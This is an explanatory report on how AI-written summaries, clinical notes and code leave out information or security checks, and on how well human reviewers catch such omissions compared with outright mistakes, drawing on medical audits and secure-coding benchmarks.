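# Omissions and Mistakes in AI Output: What Human Reviewers Notice

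## What counts as an omission, a mistake and a missed error

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft many research summaries, notes of medical consultations, pieces of computer code and other work that people then check. A mistake, or error of commission, is something wrong in the draft, such as a false figure or a faulty line of code. An omission, or error of omission, is something the draft should contain but does not, such as a side effect, a caveat or a security check. A missed error is a mistake or omission that a reviewer does not report before approving the draft.

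Whether people miss omissions more often than mistakes depends partly on what counts as an omission, and researchers use the word for several different things.

An invented example shows the differences. According to a report on a small study, a drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit) in 48 adults under 50, and two of them stopped taking it after fainting. Someone asks an AI model for a short summary and gets one of these drafts.

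- The wrong-number draft: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 16 mmHg in 48 adults under 50. Two stopped taking it after fainting."
- The no-fainting draft: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg in 48 adults under 50."
- The unqualified draft: "The drug lowers blood pressure. Two people stopped taking it after fainting."

The wrong-number draft contains a mistake, which a reviewer can confirm by checking "16" against the report. Every word of the no-fainting draft is true, so a reviewer who checks it the same way will find nothing to correct. The reviewer will notice the problem only by starting from the report and checking whether the draft covers it, or by already expecting a drug summary to mention side effects. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a paper on detecting omissions automatically, that an omitted fact leaves no stretch of output to verify.

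Checking the source against the draft, as well as the draft against the source, takes much more reading. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check every sentence of 450 AI-written consultation notes against the transcripts for hallucinations (content with no basis in the transcript), and every sentence of the transcripts against the notes for omissions. The notes came to 12,999 sentences and the transcripts to 49,590. The search for omissions therefore covered nearly four times as much text, and a reviewer who reads only the draft skips that search.

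### Why most absences are not errors

A summary has to leave things out. The full report on the blood-pressure drug would also give the make of the monitor, the name of the hospital and the time of day of each reading, but nobody would call a two-sentence summary faulty for leaving them out.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much clinicians themselves leave out. It used an AI model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with clinicians' summaries of the same stays. The model labelled 63.5% of the sentences as unrelated to anything in the summary. A typical example is the routine line saying that a review of the patient's other body systems found nothing.

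Their definition of an omission therefore combines two judgements. Each source sentence gets a salience score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a clinician would include its content. It also gets a coverage label of 0 if the content is absent from the draft, 1 if the draft reflects it indirectly and 2 if the draft states it. A candidate omission is a sentence that ranks among the most salient (the top 100, in their tests) and has a coverage label of 0. The fainting would qualify. The make of the monitor also has a coverage label of 0, but its salience is too low for its absence to count as an error.

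Readers want summaries to be selective. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls* is a study of AI summaries of phone calls in which doctors arrange to transfer heart-attack patients between hospitals. Raters noted missing laboratory tests, history and examination findings, but they also often praised the summaries for filtering out talk that the receiving team did not need.

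The importance of an omission also depends on how the output is used. Asgari and colleagues called an omission major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. By that test, the fainting is a major omission for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, but it hardly matters for a librarian sorting studies by topic.

A fact can also be partly missing, as when a draft mentions that two people left the study but not why. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% of them appeared in more than one place, so deleting a statement often leaves the fact, or a fragment of it, elsewhere in the note.

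### What fixes the things that should be there

A draft's reference standard is whatever determines what the draft should contain. The three main candidates are the source document, a specification and a professional norm. Reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same draft depending on which one they use.

The source document is the easiest standard to consult. Fox and colleagues used it, counting an omission wherever a note left out a fact that the transcript established. They point out that this is stricter than good clinical practice, because a concise note can legitimately leave facts out. The source can also be too weak a standard. If the AI model received only the study's abstract, and the abstract did not mention the fainting, the draft that leaves out the fainting omits nothing from its source.

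A specification is a statement of what the output must contain. The no-fainting draft is complete if the request was "give the effect and the number of participants in one sentence", but not if it was "list everyone who withdrew and why". Specifications are the usual standard for code, but they cover only what their writer thought of. A programmer might ask for a function that fetches a patient's record by its number and forget to add that only the patient's own doctors may see it. Code that does exactly what the programmer asked then has a missing check, which is a test that the code should make but does not.

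A professional norm fills such gaps because it applies even when the request doesn't mention it. Security practice requires the permission check. For reports of randomised trials, the relevant guideline is CONSORT. The EQUATOR Network's *1b. Structured Abstract*, which explains the guideline's item on abstracts, warns that leaving out important harms could seriously mislead readers about the balance of benefit and harm. If the blood-pressure study had been a randomised trial, the draft that omits fainting would fail as an abstract under this norm, even if neither the request nor the source mentioned fainting. However, many norms are unwritten, and professionals disagree about them.

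Researchers often avoid deciding what counts as an omission by using a human-written version as the answer key. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, defines an omission as clinically salient information that appears in the reference text, is necessary for safe care and is absent from the output. But human-written references can also contain errors and omissions. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians in two public collections, and every one had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

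Whether something counts as an omission depends on whose answers serve as the answer key. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared AI answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers and counted 68 omissions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 51 cases, however, the model's answer included information that the experts' answer lacked, and the cancer papers supported all 51 additions. If the model's answers had been the key, these would have counted as omissions by the experts.

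Even with a good source, people and models have to agree on which facts matter. Fox and colleagues asked two leading AI models to grade the importance of the same details and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). The models' kappa was 0.177. It rose to 0.662 with a written rubric, but that second test also used a different pair of models and a different set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Experiments on reviewers have the same problem. If researchers count every absent detail as an omission, reviewers will appear not to notice omissions when they may have reasonably judged that the detail did not matter.

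### Dropped qualifiers

The unqualified draft is harder to classify. The report's claim is limited to 48 adults under 50 and a fall of 6 mmHg, while "the drug lowers blood pressure" has none of these limits. A dropped qualifier is a limit of this kind (who, how many, how certain) that the source states and the summary leaves out. It starts as an omission, but it leaves a claim about people in general that is broader than the evidence, and a reviewer can point to that claim and ask "in whom?"

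Researchers classify such cases differently. Karkehabadi and colleagues treat them as omissions, and 24 of the 80 facts they removed from summaries to test their method were qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe AI models as omitting details that limit a conclusion, but they count the resulting overgeneralisations. They look for three forms. The first is the generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a shift from past to present tense, such as changing "lowered", which describes the people in the study, to "lowers", which extends the claim beyond them. The third is a recommendation where the source only described a result. The unqualified draft is a generic in the present tense, while "Doctors should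 prescribe the drug" would be a recommendation.

The change of wording affects readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people and two AI chatbots one-sentence findings worded as generics ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". On a five-point scale of how widely the finding applied, the differences were modest: the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Psychologists and biomedical researchers also read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, so the same dropped qualifier can mislead a patient without misleading a specialist.

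American securities law distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), shareholders complained that a company storing fuel oil had not discussed a coming limit on sulphur in ship fuel, although a disclosure regulation required it to. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the anti-fraud rule in question covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Half-truths are "representations that state the truth only so far as it goes" while leaving out critical qualifying information. Breaking the disclosure requirement was not enough by itself, because the silence had to make a statement the company had made misleading.

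"The drug lowers blood pressure" is a fair example of a half-truth. The draft that leaves out the fainting is closer to a pure omission, because leaving it out does not make the 6 mmHg figure misleading. If the draft also included the claim that "participants tolerated the drug well", the omission would make that claim a half-truth.

Not everyone accepts that a broader claim is an error. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a reply to Peters and Chin-Yee, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that broad claims are sometimes warranted and help make science accessible, and they did not test whether the original conclusions were justified. They claim only that someone who asks just for a summary of a text should get one as general as the text itself. That seems right for the blood-pressure drug, because results from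 48 adults under 50 cannot show what the drug does in an 80-year-old. Dropped qualifiers deserve a separate count in experiments, because a reviewer can see the overclaim in the summary and question it, but nothing in the summary points to the missing fainting.

### The same words for the reviewer's behaviour

Research on automation uses "omission" and "commission" to describe the person's errors rather than the system's. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments that included simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, people follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it.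 The table compares the two usages.

| Draft | What is wrong with the draft | What the reviewer does by approving it | Nearest automation-bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-number | Error of commission | Accepts a figure that the report contradicts | Commission error, a close match |
| No-fainting | Error of omission | Fails to notice a fact that the AI model left out | Omission error, a partial match |
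| Unqualified | Dropped qualifier | Accepts a claim broader than the report supports | Some of both |

Approving the wrong-number draft is close to a commission error because the reviewer accepts the AI model's figure of 16 even though the report with 6 is available. The no-fainting draft is a weaker match for an omission error. Skitka's participants had an aid designed to announce problems, and accurate gauges on the same screen, so they could take the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong. A summary isn't designed to warn of problems, and the report may be in a file that the reviewer never opens. Signing is also an action, which makes the approval look a little like a commission error too.

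Both usages can apply to the same case. If a second AI model that checks drafts for errors fails to flag the false 16, a reviewer who approves the draft because no flag appeared has made an omission error in Skitka's sense, while the error in the draft is one of commission. From here on, this report uses "omission" and "mistake" alone for errors in the draft and labels the reviewer's errors "automation-bias".

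Neither usage is related to omission bias in moral psychology, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act.

### Why it matters who signs

The distinction matters most where a person's approval is the safeguard. A clinician signs the AI-drafted note, and later readers treat its contents as observed fact. The European Union's AI Act relies on the same arrangement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and that providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. That awareness may well make a reviewer check the 16, but whether it helps with the missing fainting is less obvious, because a reviewer who distrusts the draft in general still doesn't know which fact is missing. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could easily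 prove automation bias in a particular case, since the correct outcome is often hard to establish. Omissions make this even harder where there is no agreed reference standard.

Two numbers describe how well a review works. The detection rate is the share of errors of a given kind that reviewers find. If 100 reviewers see the no-fainting draft and 30 of them ask about side effects, the detection rate is 30%. The false-alarm rate is how often reviewers report an error where there is none. It matters because a reviewer who sent back every draft as incomplete would catch every omission but wouldn't separate the complete drafts from the incomplete ones. To calculate either number, researchers have to know what is wrong with each draft, so they often use planted errors, which they add on purpose.

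A review protects only against errors the reviewer can notice. Suppose doctors caught 90% of the false figures in AI-drafted notes but only 30% of the missing side effects. A hospital that relied on their signatures would be protected from most wrong numbers but not from most missing side effects, and the signatures wouldn't show which notes still had errors.

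## Audits of what AI summaries and notes leave out

Several research teams have compared AI text with its source and sorted the errors by type. Most of these audits found more omissions than mistakes, often by a wide margin, but the margin depends heavily on how the auditors counted. A large audit from 2026, however, found more mistakes than omissions.

### Research summaries that drop the limits of a finding

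Peters and Chin-Yee made the largest count of dropped qualifiers, using 4,900 summaries from ten AI models. Most of these summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Two experts marked a text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained a generic claim, a present-tense result or a recommendation. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from a model, marked 100 of them again and mostly agreed (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

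The main measure, the overgeneralisation rate, is the percentage of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the percentage of original abstracts with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. ChatGPT-4o, given a plain request for a summary, produced a generalised conclusion in 65 of its 100 summaries, so its rate was 45%. The same calculation gave 69% for Meta's LLaMA 3.3, 26% for DeepSeek and 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The science abstracts are a weaker test because 88 of those 100 already made generalised claims, which left the models little to broaden.

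A LLaMA 3.3 summary called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract reported only that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks.

When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request, though the size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect also varied by model. DeepSeek went from 46 to 87 generalised summaries in 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The prompt also did not specifically tell models to keep qualifiers, which might explain why it failed to reduce generalisation, but not why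 it increased it.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with people, using 100 medical articles that specialists had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the specialists'. This comparison covered only GPT-4 models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which overgeneralised least. Peters and Chin-Yee caution that a university press office might overgeneralise more than *Journal Watch* does.

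This count covers only broadened claims, so it would miss many other omissions. For example, a past-tense summary of the blood-pressure study would pass as faithful even if it left out the fainting. The models are also old, and the newest date from March 2025. The 2026 study by Peters and colleagues did not repeat the count on newer models, but it found that chatbots consistently rated scientific generics higher than laypeople did, which might be one reason models write so many of them.

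### Clinical notes and chart summaries

Most counts of omissions come from medicine, where hospitals and clinics use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared each note with a human-checked transcript. They counted any clinical detail from the consultation that was missing from the note as an omission. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. The scribes typically left out details such as smoking habits and family history. One hallucination described a non-smoker as a pipe smoker.

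Four doctors then rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Only 5.3% of the omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the errors with those scores.

Omissions also made up most of the errors in other audits with human reviewers. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares results from Biro and colleagues (2025), Anderson and colleagues (2025) and Kernberg and colleagues (2024), in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

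| Audit | Material | Who counted | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Transcripts of consultations, given to ChatGPT-4 | Two clinical experts with a list of key elements | 86.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | Eight acted consultations, seven products | Researchers comparing notes with transcripts | 83.8% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated consultations, five products | Graders with a rubric for each case | 76.3% |
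| Biro and colleagues | Scripted consultations, two products | Residents who flagged errors and two reviewers who classified them | 83% and 54% |

Unlike these studies, which all used staged consultations or transcripts, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from real visits. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis rated 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations, usually within a few hours of the visit. An omission was anything the physician would have included if writing the note without the AI. Physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real remarks that the AI had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. The few errors they rated as a serious risk to the patient included seven omissions and nine hallucinations.

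Summaries of a patient's existing records have a similar problem. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected free-text comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a GPT-4 tool built into the hospital's record system. Two reviewers sorted the comments into themes. Missing information came up 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One physician pointed out that a summary left out the patient's tests for a kidney transplant, which one of the summarised notes mentioned. Another noticed that the tool had changed "severe" narrowing of a heart valve to "moderate". Some of the gaps may have occurred because the tool could take in only a few notes at a time, a limit that came up 27 times as a separate theme.

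These comments are some evidence that reviewers can notice omissions, because physicians mentioned missing facts without a form that asked about them. But nobody checked the summaries independently, so the number of omissions the physicians overlooked is unknown.

### Results that point the other way

Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes, identified only by letter, on the same 142 consultations. The team wrote 40 of these, and the rest were recordings of British and American consultations. This produced 565 notes, nearly all from June and August 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Two AI reviewers from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled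 findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

At least one of these findings appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3%, and omissions 23.1%. Two of the products, for example, added physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have happened. Omissions could also be serious. In one case, a clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the resulting advice but left out the diagnosis.

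The products had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name or sex that a linked record would have supplied. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the overall rate fell to 24.8% of notes. In a clinic that links its scribe to patient records, additions and wrong statements might therefore outnumber omissions by a smaller margin.

Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, nearly eliminated omissions by giving the model video as well as sound. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines, with the packets in view. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form with fields such as drug name, strength and dose. Two evaluators compared its entries with pharmacists' own records across 2,160 fields. The model made 36 mistakes and ten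 omissions with video, compared with 52 mistakes and 358 omissions with sound alone.

Much of the difference came from drug strength and form, which are printed on the packet but which people often don't say aloud. The model got 97% of these details right with video and 28% without. The audio-only scribe therefore omitted a great deal of what was on the packets, but much less of what was said aloud. The comparison also favours video somewhat, because the team had refined its instructions to the model on video recordings. The remaining omissions were probably easier to catch because the scribe was filling in a form. An omission meant that it marked a field as missing when the information was available, so a reviewer would see the gap, but would not see one in a paragraph that left out a side effect.

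For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven general practitioners invented 70 patient records. A different practitioner and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other practitioners rated both summaries. The raters judged the AI summaries less likely to omit important information. They agreed that 91.9% of the clinicians' summaries contained nothing superfluous, compared with 40.5% of the AI's, so the AI summaries may have omitted less because they included more. Overall, the clinicians' summaries scored slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00.

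This is weaker evidence than a count. Raters gave opinions on a five-point scale, and although nobody told them who had written each summary, they guessed correctly about 90% of the time. Still, it includes a human comparison, which most of the other audits lack. The census by Fox and colleagues also lacks one, so it cannot show whether AI notes are worse than the notes they replace.

### Medical advice and other uses

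An answer to a medical question can leave out something that no source document contains, such as a test the doctor ought to order. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured this with 100 cases adapted from physicians' real requests for written advice from specialists. They listed the actions, good and bad, that a doctor might plausibly take in each case, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more was an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was a mistake. An error was severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

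A study tested 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of answers could have led to severe harm if a doctor had simply followed them, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An earlier version of the study gave 23% for severe harm and 76% for omissions, and Ehud Reiter's blog post *Dont ignore omissions!* quotes those figures.

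The high share of omissions partly reflects how Wu and colleagues scored the answers. They found that their AI grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being prompted. They think a doctor who followed a plan as if it were complete would be partly at fault. That seems fair for routine follow-up, but less so for a critical test the doctor had not thought of, since catching such a test is the reason for asking the AI.

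A group of 101 generalist physicians also wrote plans for some of these cases. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those using conventional resources, but worse than leading models alone. In the chat transcripts, the model had often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans.

*IatroBench* (2026), which tested six models' medical answers for harm, also found more harm from omission than from commission in every model. Average scores for omission harm ran from 0.79 to 2.28, and no model scored above 0.61 for commission. Opus, one of the six models tested, assigned the scores, so they deserve less weight than the physicians' ratings behind the NOHARM study.

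Outside medicine, researchers have paid omissions less attention. Reiter, who studies computer-generated text, searched the papers from two major language-processing conferences in 2025. At one, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At the other, 64 mentioned "hallucination" and one mentioned "omission". This quick keyword search may have missed papers that discuss the same problem as "coverage" or "completeness". For news, Peters and Chin-Yee cite BBC research that put misrepresentation at 15% for GPT models, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Microsoft's Copilot and 34% for Google's Gemini. Those percentages do not separate false statements from missing context, so they do not show which is more common.

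### Why the published rates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. In the audit by Asgari and colleagues, doctors flagged 1.47% of the sentences in the AI notes as hallucinated and 3.45% of those in the transcripts as omitted, so the omission rate was a little over twice the hallucination rate. But the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes, so the percentages work out at roughly 190 hallucinations and 1,710 omissions, or nine omissions for every hallucination.

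The comparison changes again when omissions are counted by note, because a note with six omissions counts once. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of their notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues report, even though the census looks like an outlier when the measure is the share of errors.

Strictness affects the overall error rate even more. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of their candidate errors, from 115 notes, and had the same AI model review them under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible case for doing so, and the lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.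 Fox and colleagues do not regard either as the true rate.

Strictness explains much less of the low share of omissions in the census. Omissions were 22.3% of the errors that this model upheld under the strict instruction and 28.2% under the lenient one. Even if it had accepted every candidate, the share would have been 31.1%, far below 54%. Something earlier in the process must account for most of the gap. The search itself may be one cause, because only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for missing facts, while the other ten looked for particular kinds of mistake or misplacement.

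The share of omissions an audit finds also depends on whether minor errors are discarded before the review. Omissions in clinical notes tend to be milder than mistakes, so discarding minor errors removes a larger share of them. In the data from Draper and colleagues, omissions make up 83.8% of all errors but 60% of the serious ones. In the Davis notes, they make up 45% of the reported errors and 30% of the serious ones.

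Auditors also disagree about whether a fact in the wrong place counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 omissions that their AI reviewers had rejected, ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some other annotation schemes would count such a fact as missing if it was not in the section where a doctor would look for it.

Using human notes as the reference also distorts audits. In the two public collections that Fox and colleagues audited for their companion paper, the clinicians' notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies with the transcript in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An auditor who treated those notes as correct would miss any omission the clinician had also made, and could penalise the AI for including a fact the clinician forgot.

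The products themselves also differ. Under the same reviewers, omissions made up 83% of errors in one product that Biro and colleagues tested and 54% in the other. Age may matter too, since the census notes date from 2026 and the scribes that Draper and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues tested are from 2024 and early 2025. None of these audits separates progress in the products from differences in counting, so it is fair to conclude from the human audits that most errors in AI notes are omissions, but not to treat this as a stable fact about AI scribes.

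### What an audit cannot show

An auditor has the transcript, a definition of an omission and time to look for one, while a doctor signing a note at the end of a clinic may have none of these. Fox and colleagues say they counted what the products wrote and did not measure what a signing clinician would catch.

Their own checks show why the two can differ. They gave the clinicians the findings that survived along with some possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, without saying which were which. The physician on the team judged 29 of 30 items to be genuine errors, and the outside clinician judged all 16 to be genuine. Nearly all of them may have been genuine, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. Either way, it is much easier to confirm that a note lacks the patient's allergy when someone has already pointed to the allergy.

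When physicians count the errors, as in the studies by Taylor and colleagues and Kahl and colleagues, the totals include only the errors they noticed. If physicians miss omissions more often than mistakes, the true share of omissions in those notes is higher than reported. The Davis physicians also had a form with a specific question about missing information, which few people have when they sign a note. Experiments with planted errors avoid the undercount because the researchers already know which errors are there.

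Records of edits do not show whether physicians missed an omission. At Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unchanged, and the median note had 9% of its words altered. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the unchanged notes contained errors, so the physicians may have had nothing to correct or may have signed notes with something missing.

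## Audits of AI-generated code for missing security checks

Omissions are easier to count in code than in clinical notes because a tester can attack the finished program and see whether the attack works, though it is hard to know which attacks to try.

### A function with no wrong line

Suppose a company's website lets customers look up their invoices. The function below is simplified from an example that *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain why missing security checks are hard to find.

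```
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return invoices.find(id=number)
```

The first line of the code rejects anyone who has not logged in. The second reads the number of the requested invoice, and the third finds that invoice and returns it. Each line is correct, but none checks whether the invoice belongs to the user requesting it.

To exploit this, a customer opens her own invoice, sees that the web address ends in 1042, and changes the number to 1041. The site shows her another customer's invoice. A short script can then try every number and copy all the invoices. In November 2025, an access-control flaw in OpenReview, a platform that runs peer review for machine-learning conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

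Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem. A programmer would probably check that a logged-in customer gets the right invoice, that a visitor who has not logged in gets nothing, and that a number with no invoice returns nothing. The function passes all three tests. It fails a test in which one customer asks for another's invoice, but a programmer who thought of that test would already have thought of the ownership rule, and would probably have added the missing condition to the third line.

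Duarte and colleagues point out that the same function would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. The missing check is an omission only because this company's invoices belong to particular accounts. A reader also has to look at the rest of the application to be sure that the check is missing, since another file might already restrict customers to their own invoices.

SQL injection is a common attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, letting the user change the command. The faulty line appears in the code, and a scanner can look for the same pattern in any application. There is no such general pattern for access-control rules, such as who should own an invoice. Duarte and colleagues ran two standard scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on programs containing 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws. Semgrep alone produced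 6,398 warnings, but neither scanner found any of the 30 flaws.

### Absent checks and wrong code in the CWE catalogue

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Some of its entry names show whether something is absent or wrong. For example, *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a paper on detecting access-control flaws, cites separate entries for Missing Authorization and Incorrect Authorization. Authorization establishes what a user may do, as distinct from authentication, which establishes who the user is.

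| CWE entry | Usual kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function | Absent | Anyone can open the administrator's page without logging in |
| CWE-862, Missing Authorization | Absent | Any logged-in user can delete accounts |
| CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key | Usually absent | The invoice function |
| CWE-20, Improper Input Validation | Absent or wrong | A form accepts an order for minus five items |
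| CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption | Usually absent | Nothing limits how many requests one user can send |
| CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization | Wrong | The condition admits all staff when it should admit only managers |
| CWE-327, Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm | Wrong | The program encrypts passwords with a cipher that attackers can break |

Counting flaws by CWE label gives only a rough idea of how many security checks were missing. Of the 30 flaws that Duarte and colleagues collected, 15 were labeled CWE-639 and 10 CWE-862. Across the whole set, some fixes added a missing check, while others corrected a check that tested the wrong person, object or scope.

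### Tests of current models and agents

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It evaluates coding agents, which are AI models that can read a project's files, write code and run it. The benchmark turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: fill in a function, write a whole file, and rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code must do but never mention security.

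Two sets of hidden tests then grade the result. Functional tests check whether the program works, and security tests carry out the original attack on the running program. Before using the tests, the team confirmed that the vulnerable original passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired version passed both.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
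| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% |

Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 410 of the 450 tasks, but 297 of those solutions (about 72%) were vulnerable to the attack. A reviewer who checked only that the code worked would have accepted them.

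That figure does not apply to AI-written code in general, because every task comes from a place where a real project had a vulnerability, and the selection favoured difficult cases. The original code failed every security test by design, so the benchmark cannot show whether AI models are worse than people. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tasks, although it finished third.

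Wu, Ge and colleagues do not report what share of the failures were missing checks, but they do give results by type of weakness. Across the six models combined, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks (preventing code from reading or writing outside its allotted memory) were both working and secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control, 2.4% for server-side request forgery (tricking a server into fetching something it should not) and 0.7% for information exposure.

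Memory-safety faults are often missing checks too. In one task, the code had to follow a list of references in an image file, and the original code was vulnerable because it failed to check whether the list was empty. Five of the six models included some form of the check. In another task, the code had to read a file from an address supplied by the user. The secure version adds a single check that the file is inside a particular folder. All six models left it out, so an attacker could read the server's system files.

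AI models are much better at including checks when the need for them is apparent from the code. A careful programmer writing a loop thinks about an empty list because the loop will crash without the check. But a programmer can't tell from a working file reader that some files are off limits, and Wu, Ge and colleagues found that models were worst at rules of this kind, which the instructions never state.

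The benchmark has too few vulnerabilities per CWE entry to compare missing checks with incorrect ones. Missing Authorization had one vulnerability, and one of the 18 attempts at it succeeded. Incorrect Authorization had nine, and 20.4% of the attempts at them succeeded.

Some of the failures were plainly mistakes. In a task to import settings from an uploaded file, Kimi-K3 read the file with a method that allowed an attacker's code in it to run, while the safe solutions used a different method. Kimi-K3 also wrote 33 checks of its own work, which uncovered a problem with corrupt files, but none used a malicious file.

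### Do other benchmarks agree?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found a similar gap with older models. They gave agents 186 tasks, each of which involved adding a feature to a real Python project where a human programmer's first version had been vulnerable. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework produced the most working code, solving 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure.

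In one failure, the agent omitted a security step from a function that checks passwords. When an account has no usable password, the secure version still performs a fake check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped the fake check and returned an answer immediately. It was functionally correct, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames existed.

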